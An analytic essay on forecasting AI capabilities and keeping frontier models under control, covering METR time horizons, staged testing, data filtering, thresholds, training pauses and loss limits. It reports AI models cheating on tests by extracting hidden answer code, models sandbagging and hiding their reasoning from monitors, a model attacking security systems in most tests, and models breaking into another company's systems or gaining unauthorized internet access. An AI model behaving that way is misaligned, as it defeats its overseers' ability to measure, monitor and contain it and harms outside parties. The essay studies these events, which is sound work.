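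METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it had few tasks that long. If the longest tasks in a set take 16 hours and a model succeeds in 17 of 20 attempts at them, the simple curve gives a horizon of 16 × 17/3, or about 91 hours. With two more successes, it would give 16 × 19/1, or 304 hours.

Cheating makes the problem worse. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the horizon in two other ways.

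In the middle column below, a made-up model makes 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds without cheating in nine, cheats in ten and fails in one.

| Treatment of cheating | Made-up model | GPT-5.6 Sol (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 13 hours | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Leave it out | 144 hours | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | 304 hours | More than 270 hours |

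Counting cheating as failure assumes that GPT-5.6 couldn't have done the task honestly, while counting cheating as success treats finding a loophole as equal to doing the work. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, which is a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest estimate would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. At that estimate, it would also be below Mythos Preview.

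METR said none of the three readings was robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, and based this partly on other test scores OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. This was a sensible way to decide whether the model was dangerous, but a judgment that relies on the trend can't be used to test whether the trend still holds.

In January 2026, METR (2026) also moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. In March it corrected a statistical mistake. Neither change affected the horizons nearly as much as how METR treated GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

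### Tasks without a baseline or an answer key

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds longer tasks, which are expensive to calibrate. If three experts each spend a month on a task at $100 an hour, their time costs about $48,000, and a hundred such tasks cost nearly $5 million. If only one of the three finishes, the task's length is estimated from one person's time. If nobody finishes, the task has no measured length, so time horizons can't be used to rank problems that people can't solve.

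Answer keys have a similar limit. Specialists made the errors in FrontierMath even though they had set out to write problems with definite, checkable answers. When a strong model's answer differs from the key, someone has to find out which is wrong, and as models improve, it is more often the key. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argues that a new reasoning test cannot have all four of these convenient properties: being text only, having short tasks, being easy to grade, and covering things that human experts do better than models.

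METR's update includes some tasks that are not easy to grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that progress on some capabilities is still exponential but models are weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results depend on the opinions of a few experts, who may disagree with each other, but the tasks cover a part of research that the automatically graded ones leave out.

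This may be why test scores and everyday usefulness have diverged. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's data on its own research work. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than those extrapolations or *AI 2027* implied. METR had found that agents do worse on messy tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when automatic tests do.

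Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* is evidence of faster progress on work that is easy to check. Its author had expected AI to improve a little more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, but changed this to "a decent amount faster" after seeing agents complete very large software projects. This is compatible with Naam's data, which concern a company's ordinary research rather than projects whose success a computer can confirm. Forecasts that extend either trend to the other kind of work will probably be wrong.

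### Whether progress changes at the human level

Chess is a useful comparison because measurement continued after programs overtook people. Under the standard rating system, a person's expected score over 100 games is 1.7 points against an opponent rated 700 points higher and 0.6 points against one rated 900 points higher. Games against people would hardly distinguish those two opponents, but if they played each other, the stronger one's expected score would be 76 points out of 100. Programs kept gaining rating points for decades after they passed the world champion, and people could see this because the programs played each other.

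Results on other checkable tasks also show no sign of a barrier at the human level, although the measures become less informative once models reach it. On RE-Bench, the best score rose from 0.61 to 1.13 during 2025, passing the human expert baseline of 1 and almost exactly matching the median forecast. On ARC-AGI-3, models went from scoring below 1 percent to using fewer moves than most people within six months. METR has seen no evidence that growth in the time horizon is slowing, although its measure only covers tasks that people can complete.

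Progress could still slow at human level on other tasks. In games and formal proofs, feedback lets models go beyond imitating people. Choosing a research direction, for example, provides little such feedback, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was right. Fast progress past human experts in mathematics is therefore poor evidence about how fast models will improve at such choices.

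Models are still below people on METR's judgement tasks, so nobody has seen what happens to the trend once models reach human level. If models become better than METR's staff at designing tests, the staff's opinions will no longer be enough to rank the tests. The staff could instead run each test on new models and check whether its results predict how those models behave after release, but each answer would take months.

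## Whether control depends on prediction

Control here means the ability to choose what a system learns, limit its use, and halt its training or operation. Developers have to make these decisions even when forecasts are wrong and tests are hard to grade. A developer can have this control without knowing what its next model will be able to do. Whether it can act in time depends on how fast capabilities change and how far ahead it can predict them.

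Those who think control depends on prediction point out that safeguards take time to build. When a company discovers a dangerous ability by testing a finished model, its staff may already have been using the model for weeks. If a safeguard takes six months to build and the company gets two months' warning, it has to wait four months or proceed without it. Waiting costs money and may let a competitor get ahead. Those who disagree reply that testing in stages and leaving a margin for error already let people control many products whose effects they predict badly.

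### Trial patients and test wings

Regulators approve only about one in ten of the drugs that enter human trials, so a company's hopes for a new drug are usually disappointed. Staged trials limit the harm by giving the drug to a few dozen people first, then to hundreds, and to thousands only if the earlier results are good enough.

Engineers rely on margins as well. Aviation rules require an airliner's wing to carry 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. In 2006, an Airbus A380 wing broke in a test at about 1.45 times that load. The engineers had overestimated its strength by a few percent, and Airbus strengthened the wing before the aircraft carried any paying passengers.

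A safety margin can also fail completely. In the same year, six volunteers in London received an experimental antibody, TGN1412, at one five-hundredth of the dose that had been safe in animals. All six survived but suffered organ failure. The drug affected human immune cells in a way it had not affected the animals' cells, so the lower dose did not protect the volunteers. The staff had given the doses only minutes apart. A British inquiry later recommended giving such drugs to one person first, which would have limited the harm to one volunteer.

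Staged testing doesn't require anyone to predict a product's exact behaviour if the first stage can contain a surprise and someone knows roughly how fast the danger grows between stages. Both conditions are harder to meet with language models. A model has all the abilities training gave it from the first time it runs, so testing can't begin with the equivalent of a low dose, although the developer can restrict which people and computers the model reaches. The growth in danger is also harder to estimate because AI developers have no agreed unit of capability, as engineers have newtons for the load on a wing.

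### Leaving a subject out of the training data

Choosing the training text gives a developer some control before the model exists. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text on biology that could help someone make a biological weapon, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of that subject, and the team saw no loss of ability on unrelated tests.

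The team was mainly concerned with open models, which anyone can download and retrain. Safeguards added in post-training usually fail after a few dozen steps of fine-tuning on harmful text. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Their resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of the models with post-training safeguards that the team used for comparison.

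Filtering did not remove the models' ability to read and reason, so they could still use hazardous text when it was in the prompt, as it might be if a model could search the web. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend filtering as one layer of protection among several.

A developer can filter biology texts out of training data without predicting when a model would have become dangerous, but has to choose the subject in advance. Filtering works best when the danger lies in specific facts. It would work less well for Claude Mythos Preview's ability to write software exploits, which Anthropic attributes to general improvements in coding and reasoning. Removing every text that helps a model find faults in programs would also remove much of what helps it repair them. A much larger model might also work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remains, and an experiment at 6.9 billion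 parameters can't rule this out.

### Thresholds and the distance between tests

Developers tie safeguards to test results for abilities they can't filter out. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. At Critical, it also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Such a rule doesn't need to specify when a model will reach either level. OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023, well before its models approached either level in cybersecurity.

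The rule works only if the developer tests often enough and acts before the model reaches the dangerous level. In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), Anthropic promised to test its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute. It aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger them at about one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the level of concern. This margin was larger than the gap between tests, so training could continue during testing.

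The right margin depends on how steeply the ability rises. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5 percent of attempts, and its developer wants to act before the rate reaches 50 percent. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are then 0.053. On an S-shaped curve, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by a constant. Here are two made-up curves:

| Increase in odds per tenfold compute | Success rate at the test | Success rate after four times the compute |
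|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 5% | 24% |
| 400 times | 5% | 66% |

On the first curve, the developer has time for another test. On the second, the model passes the dangerous level before the next test, so the developer would have had to act while the success rate was still below 3 percent. That rate is easy to miss, because a model that succeeds 2.6 percent of the time has about a one-in-four chance of failing 50 attempts in a row. A developer who relies on a safety margin therefore has to forecast how steeply the success rate will rise instead of the date it will reach the dangerous level. The slope is easier to estimate for skills that have risen steadily in earlier models than for those that have not yet appeared.

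Better tools can also use up the margin without further training. Davidson and colleagues estimated that tools improved results on some tests as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would, well above Anthropic's factor of six.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI's experience with cybersecurity in 2026 supports parts of both arguments. In December 2025, Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025), a short Bloomberg item, reported that the company was planning as though new models could pose a High risk. Two months later, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. To plan this way, the company needed to know only that a model might reach that level soon, not which model would.

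A model reaches the higher Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was then unreleased. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of test results. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every application in which the model acted as an agent.

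OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the classification on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

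Confirmation took 25 days. Because OpenAI acted when it could no longer rule the level out, it gained more than three weeks to strengthen its safeguards before release. But the warning came from testing an existing model, and some safeguards were late. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had monitored the training runs it considered riskiest, but not every run in which models used tools. It expanded the monitoring after a July incident in which its models broke into another company's systems. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computation it monitors.

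Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that some AI safety experts outside OpenAI thought in July that the earlier models involved in that month's incident might already have crossed one of the company's red lines. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, not Critical. The definition allows this disagreement because people can differ about how many systems are "many" and how well protected they must be.

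Limiting who can use a model is the closest equivalent to a staged drug trial. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that in June the US government asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved partners at first. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI later made Astra broadly available but gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

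Such limits depend partly on the model refusing other users. When OpenAI tested prompts designed to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed 59 percent of the time. OpenAI therefore adds other safeguards, including classifiers that look for misuse and stricter limits for accounts that seem risky.

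### Pauses without a forecast

OpenAI also paused training twice between July and September 2026. After the July incident, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, until 28 August. In September, a model in training gained unauthorized internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* reports that training resumed on 1 October without access to the live internet.

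A developer can evidently pause training without a forecast, but both pauses came after something had gone wrong. They also helped OpenAI find other weaknesses. The company had left its training environments connected to a few services for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that agents searching for flaws found them in almost every one of these services. According to Adevărul's *OpenAI oprește antrenarea celor mai noi modele*, the company expects to have to pause again as the technology develops.

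The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of staged testing. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI dropped Astra's planned successor in September after it did worse in safety tests. OpenAI stopped the release before the public could use the model, and nobody had to predict the test results, but the company had to be willing to give up a product it had already paid to train.

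A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer limit or stop its use, because other people can keep copies and run them on their own computers. The developer cannot withdraw the model if its testing was wrong, so it needs either a larger safety margin before release or safeguards that are hard to remove, such as filtering the training data.

### Models that recognise a test

The main objection to relying on tests is that they show only what testers manage to elicit, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 92 percent for people.

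Newer models seem more able to cheat on a test unnoticed, though recognising a test doesn't mean that a model will cheat on it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could avoid detection when OpenAI pushed it to underperform deliberately. Astra also had more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it wrote in its reasoning, which makes that reasoning less useful to monitors. These results mostly come from tests in which researchers told the model to evade them, so they are evidence of ability rather than habit.

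Good behaviour is particularly hard to interpret when a model may have recognised that it was being tested. In one OpenAI evaluation, models were given very hard hacking tasks and had an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. Astra may have learned to respect limits, or it may have recognised that the opportunity was a test. The result is encouraging in either case, but only the first explanation gives a reason to expect the same behaviour in real use.

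Tests of ability are easier to defend. A model that builds a working exploit has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the situation, so only failures are ambiguous. Testers can check some failures by training the model on the task. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide certain skills unless the prompt contained a password, then fine-tuned them without it. A few good demonstrations often restored the hidden skill completely. Reinforcement learning also often worked when no demonstrations were available.

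This reply has limits. Researchers had taught those models to hide their skills by a simple rule, and a model that underperformed as part of a plan might also resist the training. Testers also need good demonstrations or a reliable way to grade answers, and both are scarce for tasks beyond human experts. A model's failure on a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety for the most capable models, and their developers need a larger safety margin.

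### What European law asks developers to forecast

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to forecast training compute, which is easy because they have to plan a large run's compute in advance. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or of learning that it will. A developer can meet this notification requirement without predicting anything the model will do.

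The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires more of developers, who can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The code also requires a safety margin that allows for abilities the tests may have missed and for improvements after testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets such obligations for risks including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

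A rough estimate can be enough for these purposes. If a company sees a 20 percent chance that its models will reach the next tier within six months, and the safeguards take six months to build, it has good reason to start now. If the model arrives a year later than expected, the company has built the safeguards early. But these forecasts cover only the risks that a company has thought to define.

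### A limit on the loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes a form of control that doesn't require anyone to name the dangerous skill. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that developers should compare their models by log-perplexity, another name for the loss. They should then agree on limits, based on this and other measurements, that they will not pass until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One milestone he suggests is a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

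OpenAI measured the loss of its pretrained models on a fixed set of company code kept out of training. The figures in the first two rows and the range in the last row come from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The third row describes the model that began solving long-standing open problems in mathematics.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct next token |
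|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could easily have foreseen which abilities would appear at which loss. He doesn't know which will appear in the next range of loss, and he says that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He proposes stopping at an agreed loss because of this uncertainty.

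A developer would still need to predict the loss to avoid passing the limit by accident. The best forecasts are accurate enough for this. An error of 0.2 percent, like Marin's for its largest Delphi run, would be less than 0.002 at a loss of 0.76. But the official forecast for Marin's 535-billion-parameter model was off by an average of 0.058 during early training, nearly the difference between 0.76 and 0.70. A developer could check the loss during the run and stop early if it had agreed to do so.

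The loss of a pretrained model also does not measure what post-training adds. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In that time, models learned to reason at length and became far more capable. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have done little to slow that progress. This is a strong reason to combine a limit on loss with tests of the finished model, which Pachocki's phrase "other measurements" allows.

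Losses are also hard to compare across companies, because each company divides text into tokens differently. A loss of 0.8 per token equals 0.29 bits per byte of text if a token averages four bytes, but 0.38 if it averages three. Microsoft avoided the problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's own evaluation set, divided into the same tokens, and reported a loss of 0.819. Other developers would need a shared test set and a unit such as bits per byte. If the test set became public, they would also have to keep it out of their training data.

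According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, Pachocki did not name a first limit or a starting date. To choose a limit, developers would have to decide how much unknown ability they are willing to risk. Past losses offer some guidance, but the largest recent gains in mathematics and cybersecurity came at losses below 0.8, where developers have the least experience.
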